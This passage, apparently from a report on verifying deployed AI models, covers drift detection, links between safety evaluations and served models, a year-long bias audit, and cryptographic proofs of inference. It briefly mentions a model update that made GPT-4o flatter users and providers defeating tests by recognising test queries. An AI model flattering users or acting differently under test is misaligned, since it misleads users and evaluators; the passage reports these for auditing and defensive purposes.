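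In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the version, the software running the model, and the numerical precision (from 16 to 8 bits). Stability Monitor detected each of these changes at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the smallest change they tried, and no single check would have been convincing.

They also followed Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, at several providers. In November 2025 they detected no changes in the service run by its developer, Moonshot, while almost every check of DeepInfra's service set off an alarm. In December an alarm went off for Parasail, and the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers. The alarm had correctly detected a change in Parasail's service, although the model itself was the same.

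### Honest variation and partial substitution

The Parasail case raises a difficulty in catching dishonest providers. Honest companies serve the same weights with different software, chips and settings, so a test that compares each of them with one exact reference may wrongly flag them all. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead tests whether a service fits any of a range of legitimate set-ups. The researchers tried it on 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and on six substitute models. One audit takes 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in API charges, and a few minutes of local computing to score the answers with the claimed model. Because the scoring requires that model's weights, the method suits open-weight models, as does the rank-based test.

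*API-TAIL* also targets services that replace only a small share of answers. If one request in ten goes to a cheaper model, no single answer looks suspicious, and nine-tenths of the evidence points to an honest service. Allowing for more kinds of honest variation makes these substitutions even harder to detect.

Another approach is to ignore minor adjustments on purpose. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that estimates how much of a service's output comes from a different model. The estimate was 0.53 when the researchers replaced the model completely and 0.04 when they only changed the original model's temperature slightly. A complete replacement should ideally score 1, so the estimate is better for flagging a possible replacement than for measuring how much of the output it affects.

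The same work reports that text alone could perfectly separate two services running Qwen3-235B, one at 16-bit and the other at 8-bit precision. The services belonged to different providers, so other differences between them may have helped, which could explain why this result is better than the poor ones for 8-bit models above. For DeepSeek V3.2 at 8-bit and 4-bit precision, the score was only 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5.

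Some researchers also try to identify the replacement model. When asked for a random number, models give some answers more often than others, and these biases differ between models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses such biases to recognise a model's family, or check a claimed identity, from one-token answers. This could help after an alarm by showing whether the service now behaves like another known model. It is less useful for an ordinary update, where the old and new versions belong to the same family.

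### What an alarm leaves open

Detecting a change does not identify its cause, because new weights, a new system prompt and new chips can all produce the same test result. In one case at the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text. They asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

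An alarm also does not show whether the model has become more dangerous or worse at its work. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of the distance between services explained about 39% of the variation in how much the services' scores on coding problems differed, so it is a rough guide at best. A detector running in April 2025 might have shown that GPT-4o had changed, but someone would still have had to test for flattery to find out that it now flattered people.

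The cheap tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run expensive ones. An evaluator could check a closed model every hour for a few dollars a year and repeat a full safety evaluation only after an alarm. This would work for a model that changes a few times a year, but it would help much less with one that changes as often as Cursor's Composer, because the alarm would almost always be on. For such a system, the evaluator would do better to test for shifts in a quantity that matters in itself, such as the refusal rate.

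An alarm is stronger evidence of a change than the absence of an alarm is of no change. A statistical test can miss a small change, and it can only detect changes that affect the responses to its own prompts. For example, if Anthropic changed its rule for routing Opus 5.5's cybersecurity requests, a monitor that sends the letter "x" would not detect it, even though the answers to dangerous questions might be completely different. Comparing answers could also miss the hidden fragility described earlier.

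A provider that recognises test queries can defeat some tests, which is one reason for interest in secure hardware that could prove which model is running. A provider can also block a test without meaning to hide anything. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

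Log probabilities are the most valuable signal to keep, but they can also help outsiders copy parts of a model. Chauvin asks providers to return them especially for open-weight models and for models well behind the leading ones, where theft is not a threat. Under that compromise, evaluators of the most capable closed models would still have to rely on the text the models produce.

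## Whether published evaluations still describe the served model

Safety results for a model apply to a company's service only if the service runs the model that the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "chain of custody" for a checkable link between the tested model and the served one. Statistical detection cannot establish this link, because an outsider usually has no answers from the tested model to compare with the service's answers.

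Abraham and Bucknall looked for a link between published evaluations and the served model at nine companies that run their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about each company's public documents and ordinary API access, such as how much notice customers get before a model is removed and whether safety reports name the exact version tested. Four more questions cover seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock, that run other companies' models.

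The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The totals are a weak measure of the chain of custody because they also cover matters such as whether a changelog is machine-readable, so the answers to individual questions are more informative.

| What an outsider can find | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
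| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of fixed snapshots that customers can request | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match an API response to its safety evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

Most of the companies publish real safety results, but none lets outsiders connect those results to the model that answers a request. Changelogs help only a little, because the eight companies that keep one use it mainly to record launches and prices. Four companies document changes in the behaviour of existing versions according to the paper's text, but only three do according to the score code printed beside it. Only two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using.

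One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 evidence entries supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently. A second rater might well have changed some totals by a point or two. The zeros are probably more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples to them. A zero means they found no public evidence, though the company may still keep good internal records.

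### Following GPT-5 through the chain

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as their worked example because OpenAI documented it in unusual detail. Suppose an auditor wants to know which safety results apply to a hospital's software that sends requests to "gpt-5", and starts by looking up that name. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5* lists one snapshot under the alias, gpt-5-2025-08-07, and describes snapshots as keeping a model's performance and behaviour consistent.

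OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not say which dated snapshot of each was tested, so an auditor cannot tell from the card whether the scores still describe the served model.

A careful auditor could infer slightly more. According to the card, the API gives direct access to the thinking model, and the card's publication date, 7 August 2025, matches the date in the snapshot's name. So gpt-5-2025-08-07 is very probably a version of gpt-5-thinking. It may not be the exact version tested, since companies run many of their tests before a model is final. The dates also don't help with gpt-5-main, the faster model. In the OpenAI forum post *Feature Request*, a user asked for a dated snapshot of gpt-5-main so that its behaviour would not change after researchers had published their results.

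The link is weaker still for people who use ChatGPT. At launch, a router chose between the fast model and the thinking model for each request, and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. A score for gpt-5-thinking therefore describes only some of the answers that a ChatGPT user received. OpenAI wrote that it continuously trained the router on signals such as users switching models. The router was therefore learning from use, and it could send the same question to a different model a month later even if neither model had changed. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that OpenAI deliberately presents GPT-5 in a way that makes it unclear what "the model" is.

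The card also compares gpt-5-thinking with OpenAI's older model o3. OpenAI warned that it had tested the latest version of o3, whose scores might differ from those published when o3 came out. A reader who compares the card's scores for gpt-5-thinking with o3's original scores may therefore get a different result from OpenAI's.

Even if OpenAI now named the snapshot on the card, the auditor would have to take the company's word that the API was running it. Each API response includes a model name, but the provider fills in that name, so it does not prove which weights produced the answer, and it does not identify the system prompt or filters. OpenAI's usage policies also cover the whole service, so the auditor cannot tell which version of the rules applied when the company ran its tests.

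Anthropic came closest to showing that its published evaluations describe the model it serves. It documents fixed names for its models from Claude 4.6 onwards, and it reports in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the card's scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores may not describe the model that customers use.

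Later cards are more helpful to readers. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 includes a dated list of corrections, one of which explains that certain concerns apply to an earlier version of the safeguards. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 on its chatbot site, claude.ai, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results, so readers can see that the model and the chatbot behave differently. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports results under the product name. Better cards can fix the naming problem, but readers cannot use them to verify what a server is running.

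### One name, many models

A test result that identifies a model only by its everyday name can go out of date quickly. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" between May 2024 and December 2025, two of them a week apart. The March 2025 release raised the model's score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4, so a February result would have badly understated the ability of the model served in April.

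In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at yet another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. DeepSeek also changes the models behind its new names. In July it put a retrained model behind "deepseek-v4-flash", and in September it began sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

DeepSeek published the version and date of each of these updates, so a researcher who recorded the date of every test can work out which model answered. This is harder when a company publishes only the snapshot that each alias currently points to. In a forum thread called *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when OpenAI had started pointing "gpt-4o" to its August 2024 snapshot. The reply listed the snapshots behind various aliases but not the dates of the switches, so a researcher could not use it to determine which snapshot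 had answered an older request.

Some aliases are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that "chat-latest" switched to a newer model on 24 June 2026, and OpenAI updated it again on 7 October to keep up with ChatGPT. Such an alias is useful for someone who wants the newest chatbot model, but a poor choice for a study that others should be able to repeat.

The same model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, which OpenAI's own API does not, so a refusal rate measured on one may be wrong for the other. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. DeepSeek's API and app can also differ. Since November 2026, developers have been able to switch on a check that reviews inputs and outputs for risks, so the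 results of a safety test of the API depend on whether the tester used it.

Replicate, a model host, already has a much better naming system. It labels each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from the deployment's contents that changes if any part of them changes, and it keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that the technology is ready and that other companies have simply not offered it. They slightly overstate the case when they say that a recorded hash lets an evaluator verify that the served model is identical. The hash identifies the exact version, but a remote customer still has to trust Replicate to run that version.

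### An audit repeated after a year

The scorecard shows that outsiders can't confirm the link between a test and a service, but it doesn't measure how much this affects a result. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured the effect by repeating a fairness audit over 13 months, with 248,400 API calls in total.

In each call, a model played a venture capitalist. It read a short pitch for a start-up and a line about its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each study the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender and university changed. There were 36 names from six origin groups. Half of the founders had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half at the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. The 216 combinations of name and university, repeated 25 times each, made 5,400 calls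 for one run of one model.

Facchini audited four models on 14 September 2025 and tried to repeat the audit a year later. By then Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used for the audit. DeepSeek had released that model's weights, so someone with enough hardware could still run it, though perhaps not with Together's settings. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available through the service used for the audit.

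In 2025 that model gave founders from the elite universities €16,950 more on average, and a year later €12,966 more. Facchini reports such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual amounts. By this measure, the gap was 0.47 in the first run and 0.37 in the second, or about four-fifths of its earlier size. A third run five weeks later gave 0.38.

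The evidence that this one preference shrank is mixed. The fall is statistically significant if each of the thousands of calls counts as a separate observation. But the calls used only 36 names, and the fall is not significant in a stricter test that accounts for differences between individual names. The main evidence for a change is a joint test of nine effects, including gender, origin and the country of the university, which was significant even with the stricter method (p = 0.005). For example, the model favoured founders with French names over those with White American names in 2025 (d = 0.30), but showed no such preference a year later.

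Facchini had saved the exact prompts, and the files from both years were identical, so a change in wording could not explain the difference. But the 2025 records do not include the model name that the API returned, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. Only the program that sent the requests shows which model Facchini asked for.

### What the successors did

A company using a retired model would normally move to its successor, so Facchini tested the successors too. The table gives the preference for elite universities in each pair of models. The OpenAI models ran on the same day in September 2026, while the other pairs compare a model from 2025 with one from 2026.

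| Provider | Older model | Gap (€) | d | Successor | Gap (€) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 12,966 | 0.37 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24,987 | 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32,141 | 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21,051 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 31,421 | 0.24 | V4 Pro | 75,055 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Large 2411 | 24,084 | 0.23 | Large 2512 | 19,691 | 0.51 |

Every model preferred the elite universities, including Claude Fable 5.1, which had no predecessor in the study. The sizes of these preferences are harder to compare. Mistral's d more than doubled even though its gap in euros shrank, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. Whether an auditor concluded that the preference had grown or shrunk would therefore depend on which measure they used.

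DeepSeek's result is the most instructive because the gap in funding rates widened while the gap in amounts shrank. The older model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund an elite founder than another founder, and the newer one was 33 points more likely. The funding rate for elite founders rose from about 62% to 91%, while the rate for the others barely changed. Among the founders who did get money, however, the gap fell from €30,435 to €9,403. A company that kept testing only the amounts would have recorded a large improvement and missed the wider gap in who got funded.

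When Facchini tested all nine effects together, each successor differed from its predecessor. For the university preference alone, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. The two DeepSeek audits were a year apart, so it is uncertain how much of that change came from the new model. The OpenAI comparison avoids this problem, but its university result was not significant after the correction.

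### Can a bias outlast the evidence for it?

Facchini separates two ways an audit result can go out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it serves it, for example by altering a filter or default setting. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the model's name comes to refer to a different model or stops working. For example, on 8 October Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

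The outputs alone cannot show which of these happened to GPT-4.1. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that these changes can affect a model's output, which would be version drift. Such a change could plausibly explain the audit's results, but OpenAI has not documented a specific one that would account for them.

Facchini's main argument, called evidence anchoring, is that a bias can persist after the evidence for it goes out of date. Models from different companies learn from similar data, so they may all pick up the same preference. An audit measures only one model on one date. When the provider replaces that model, the finding that language models favour elite universities may still be true, but the measured size of the effect is no longer reliable. The provider decides when the evidence stops applying, even though the company using the model has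 to answer for its decisions.

The persistence half has good support for this preference. The preference appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October 2026, Facchini tried six models on six different pitches, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes, and the preference held in 33 of the 36 combinations after correction. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

But every pitch was still a request for investment, and Facchini chose this preference as a test case partly because it was large and common to all the models. That makes it a poor guide to how long biases last in general. The preference for French names disappeared, which may show that some biases don't last, but that finding rests on few names and did not pass the stricter test on its own. To tell whether a bias is the kind that lasts, auditors would have to test several models, or the same one again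 later.

The argument that published evaluations expire is obviously right when a model disappears. It is less well supported when the model's name stays the same, because only GPT-4.1 lasted a full year. Facchini also acknowledges developing the theory after seeing the data from September 2025 and September 2026, so those results are a weaker test of the theory than if it had come first.

Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, and the gap in euros nearly doubled. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, and so cannot say whether this was a real change or ordinary variation. If a model can vary that much without being updated, a difference between two yearly audits is weak evidence of an update. GPT-4.1 was much steadier over the same five weeks, which makes its result somewhat more credible.

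Whether a result has expired also depends on how much error its users can accept. Facchini's data rule out a change of 0.20 or more in GPT-4.1's university preference over the year, so a regulator who only wanted to know whether the preference was roughly moderate could have kept using the 2025 figure. The data do not rule out a change that large for French names. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. This study gives a reason to question that period but doesn't show what period would be better. Facchini prefers to tie new audits to changes in the model, and Abraham and Bucknall propose similar triggers.

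### How much warning customers get

Facchini also read the providers' policies and contracts. The table shows the minimum notice each provider promised before retiring an ordinary model and what happened to the models in the audit.

| Provider | Promised notice | Notice in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
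| Anthropic | 60 days | No audited model retired |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |
| Google | None | About 3½ months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

None of these promises covers a year. They also appear in documentation that the providers can edit, and Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in only two cases, OpenAI and Mistral, and both companies gave less than they had promised.

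OpenAI's retirement table confirms that the company announced GPT-4.1's retirement on 14 October 2026 and will shut the model down on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason in this case. The table also shows that OpenAI gave exactly the promised six months' notice for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and o3. The two cases of short notice are therefore good evidence that customers cannot count on the full notice period, but not that providers usually ignore it.

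### When researchers can no longer repeat a study

OpenAI is due to shut down o3 and gpt-5-2025-08-07, the snapshot in the worked example, on 11 December 2026. After that, outsiders with ordinary API access will be unable to rerun either side of the comparison in the GPT-5 system card. GPT-4o is due to be shut down the following January. Several of the experiments on learning agents described earlier used GPT-4o or GPT-5, so other researchers will be able to repeat their methods but not check their numbers for those models.

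A company can retire a model from different services at different times. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave the API unchanged for the time being. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had already listed one API name, "chatgpt-4o-latest", for removal on 17 February. The dated GPT-4o snapshots stayed available much longer. Researchers could keep testing those snapshots, but the results would not necessarily describe the GPT-4o that people had used in ChatGPT.

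Other hosts sometimes give researchers extra time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown by asking its sales team, but this is unlikely to suit an academic who wants to check one table of results. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights for as long as the company exists, so evaluations could be rerun later, but only if Anthropic agrees to run the old model.

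The most practical safeguard is to test the old model and its replacement side by side before the old one is shut down. Facchini could do this only for the OpenAI pair, which is the only comparison where the passing of a year cannot explain the difference. The runs took a day, so even Together AI's two weeks' notice would be enough for an audit that was already prepared, though designing a new study in that time would be much harder. OpenAI's API now lists shutdown dates in machine-readable form, so an evaluator could schedule a last run automatically.

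Retirement also affects experiments that need more than a model's answers. When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of it, and the company is now closing its self-service fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used the service lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new training after 6 January 2027. The service has let outsiders see how a closed OpenAI model changes when it learns from new data. Once it closes, they will need a special arrangement with the company, or an open-weight model instead.

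## Proving which model was served without revealing its weights

A company could show, without revealing its weights, that its live service runs the model evaluated in its safety report. It would publish a commitment, a short code that matches only one set of weights, and the evaluator would copy that code into the report. Each later answer would come with evidence that those weights produced it. Today customers can only trust the company or run statistical tests on the answers.

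### Hashes

The simplest commitment is a hash of the weights, the kind of code that Replicate calculates from each deployment. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Hashing takes very little computation, and the hash reveals nothing useful because an outsider could use it only to check a guess of the whole model. A system prompt may be short enough to guess, so the provider should add a secret random number to it before hashing.

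Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers may worry that an exact version label would reveal design changes. The researchers suggest arbitrary identifiers that carry no information about the model. A hash of the weights serves the same purpose, with the advantage that a company cannot reuse it for different weights.

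Anyone can hash an open-weight model and compare the result with the published hash. With a closed model, outsiders have to trust that the company hashed the weights it runs. Publishing a hash still commits the company to a claim that an inspector with access to its servers could check later.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The software then hashes the model's weights as it loads them and adds that hash to the signed statement. The customer checks the signature, compares the hashes with those in the safety report, and encrypts the request so that only the isolated program can read it.

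Customers then have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the maker's master keys, the chip's firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The provider, whose honesty is in question, also has the chips in its own data centre. A signed hash of unknown software proves little, so someone has to review the software first. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) concludes that providers would need to use open-source serving software and give customers a way to check the model's hash.

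The protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With one request at a time, the protection cut output from 117 to 99 tokens per second, a loss of 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a busy service runs, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of 3%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, but *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5% to 20.2% for Mistral 7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B under load.

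*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential computing on newer B200 chips reduced performance by 1% to 3% with careful configuration and by 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so the low figure deserves some caution. They attribute the spread partly to a fixed overhead per operation, which matters less as batches grow, and partly to encrypting the traffic between chips. Tests on a single chip leave out that traffic, but the largest models need many chips.

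The overhead of secure hardware is therefore low enough for use now, but adoption is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, describes servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can decrypt any data. Anthropic presents this as research into protecting weights and users' data, not into identifying models for customers, although such a server could also report a hash of its model's weights. Song says the method works only on particular chips, which exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A provider that also used those chips could cover only part of its service.

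### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, customers do not have to trust the chip maker either. The provider commits to the weights, runs the model, and produces a file showing that the committed weights gave this output for this input. The file reveals nothing else about the weights, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer.

Checking must take much less computation than running the model again, and random tests make that possible. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two large matrices, A and B, gives C. A checker can choose a random list of numbers r and test whether A(Br) = Cr. For n-by-n matrices, this takes about n² steps, compared with n³ for ordinary multiplication. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near two billion and each number in r is drawn from the full range of values, a wrong C passes at most about once in two billion tries. Proof systems apply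 related tests to every step of a model, using commitments so that the checker never sees A.

Producing the proofs used to be very slow. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for a far larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains how FlashProve lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the measurements. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system and compares it with FlashProve.

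| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion weights) |
| Length of each text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
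| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What it checks | One token by default | Every token, the random sampling and where the reply stops |

Sable is unsuitable for closed models as it stands, because each proof exposes a little of the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method, which commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through the network. An earlier zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds for Llama 2 7B. But the faster method's proofs include the weights on those paths, so it also suits auditors better than the public.

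Proving replies with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as long as serving them with standard software on the same number of chips, and 94 times as long under the heaviest load tested. A provider could instead prove only a sample of replies. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computing it needs. If an auditor chose 300 replies at random after customers had received them, a provider that had used another model for 1% of replies would have a 95% chance of being unable to prove at least one. This assumes that each proof covers the whole reply. A proof of one token is much weaker, because two similar models often choose the same token. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token, but according to Solberg it uses a looser criterion and does not check the random sampling.

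Customers also have to trust the software that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol works, and wrote one of its two checkers in Lean. The company does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. The program that produces the proofs has not been verified in this way. A bug in that program could not make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could expose information about the weights.

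A subtler problem is that both systems prove the computation of a modified model. Ordinary chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so an exact proof needs a version that uses only integers. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagrees with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These differences need not make the model worse. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But for the proof to support a safety report, the evaluator has to test the integer version and the provider has to serve it.

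Song's FlashProve-Next keeps the provider's normal arithmetic and checks randomly chosen blocks of the computation, allowing for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default, the system makes 105 checks of each of three kinds and guarantees detection only if at least half the work is wrong, so a provider could skip just under half the work in every reply without guaranteed detection. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 checks of each kind, or about 6.6 times as much checking.

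Song argues that most realistic cheating is coarser than this, since sending a whole request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong. That seems right for checking which model answered, but the scale is still small. One proof for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has yet to prove that this faster version of the system hides everything it should.

Commercial products may follow soon. noze reports that the start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding. Its system handles up to 16,000 tokens but also relies on integer arithmetic, and the company calls its measurements early results.

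The same techniques can also prove a model's evaluation score. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combined proofs of a model's answers into a certificate showing that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score. If the certificate and the live service used the same commitment to the weights, a reader could confirm that the score belonged to the served model without trusting the evaluator's records. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, proving the answers to 10,000 test questions would cost about $640, though a closed model would need a system that hides the weights.

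### Instructions, filters and routing

A commitment to weights alone would not have covered OpenAI's first fix to GPT-4o in April 2025, which changed only the system prompt. Song's commitment also includes hidden prompts, the number format, the sampling rule and the stopping rule, so a provider that changed the system prompt would need to publish a new commitment. It leaves out external filters, the models that summarise hidden reasoning, and tool results. Song suggests giving each additional model its own commitment.

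Routing is partly easier to check. If Anthropic attached a proof to every answer sold as Opus 5.5, the commitment would show which answers came from the older Opus 4.8. It would show why the router chose that model only if the proof also covered the routing rule. Secure hardware can cover filters and routers together if they all run inside the software that the chip measures. For a system with memory, the provider would also have to commit to the stored notes each time they changed.

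### Hiding the questions from the developer

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests secret. A developer could train on the questions, and questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous to share. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. In their example, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, because running the fully private version through a company's API could have exposed its questions.

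Secure hardware can hide the evaluator's questions from the provider. Zero-knowledge proofs cannot, because the provider has to read a question to run the model on it. With secure hardware, the developer loads encrypted weights, the evaluator sends encrypted questions, and an isolated program releases only the scores. Both sides have to inspect that program beforehand, and the developer has to accept being unable to screen the questions for misuse. Encrypting the weights also guards against model theft, one of seven security risks listed in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

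Another option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The company Belfort runs Llama 3.1 8B this way, but according to its *Current limitations*, a question can have at most 128 tokens, the question and answer together can have at most 513, and users cannot ask follow-up questions. That is enough for multiple-choice tests but far too short for testing an agent.

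### When the weights keep changing

Every update to the weights needs a new commitment. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to Maverick, which is trivial for a model that changes every few months. If a model of that size were updated on Composer's five-hour cycle, the commitment would take up 13% of each cycle. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, needs 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion weights.

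Heavy use can exhaust a commitment even if the model is never updated. To keep the weights hidden, one FlashProve commitment covers only about 16 million requests. Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million a day, so proving every request would use up a commitment in under an hour. If each user had separate weights, committing to a million copies at 39 minutes each would take 74 years of machine time per update. Committing to a shared base and a small file of changes for each user should take much less time.

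Proving which model was served does not show whether an update is safe. A hash of the weights changes as completely after a tiny change to one weight as after a full retraining, and a provider can produce valid proofs for a version that nobody has tested. For a system that changes every few hours, outsiders would get an exact list of versions but no safety results for most of them.

### A fixed base with removable updates

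Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, try to let a model learn without changing the file that evaluators tested. Their method uses the rounding in 4-bit models. Suppose the nearest values a file can store for one weight are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Anything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, and Liu and colleagues call this range a cell. Training may move the weight to 0.23, but it still rounds to the original 0.2.

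Each served weight equals ŵ + M·tanh(u), where ŵ is the stored value, u is what training adjusts, and M is small enough to keep the weight inside its cell, the range of values that round to the same number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of that range. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the original model exactly. The method taught published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. In the largest test, all 24 billion weights under the constraint still rounded to their original values.

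However, the room for updates runs out. In a sequence of six learning tasks on a model with 8 billion weights, the score on newly taught material fell from 0.76 for the first task to 0.38 for the last. After every second task, the researchers had to make room by rounding the updated model into a new base file, which ended the link to the old one. Each new base lowered scores on general benchmarks by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The learning itself lowered scores more. Over a full cycle, they fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three benchmarks and by 13.7 points on a test of common-sense reasoning. To limit forgetting, the method also required repeated retraining on samples of earlier material.

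Liu and colleagues say that safety and quality tests of the base do not carry over to the updated model. Their method still gives an exact reference point and limits how far each weight can move. An ordinary add-on file would preserve the base equally well, so the limit is the main addition, along with less forgetting in most of their comparisons. The limit is weak protection for behaviour, since the fragile models described earlier became unsafe after a single training step, and Liu and colleagues expect that the same space could hold changed behaviour as well as facts. Anyone can check the rounding on an open-weight model, but with a closed model outsiders would need a further proof that the served weights round to the committed base.

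## When rules require an updated system to be tested again

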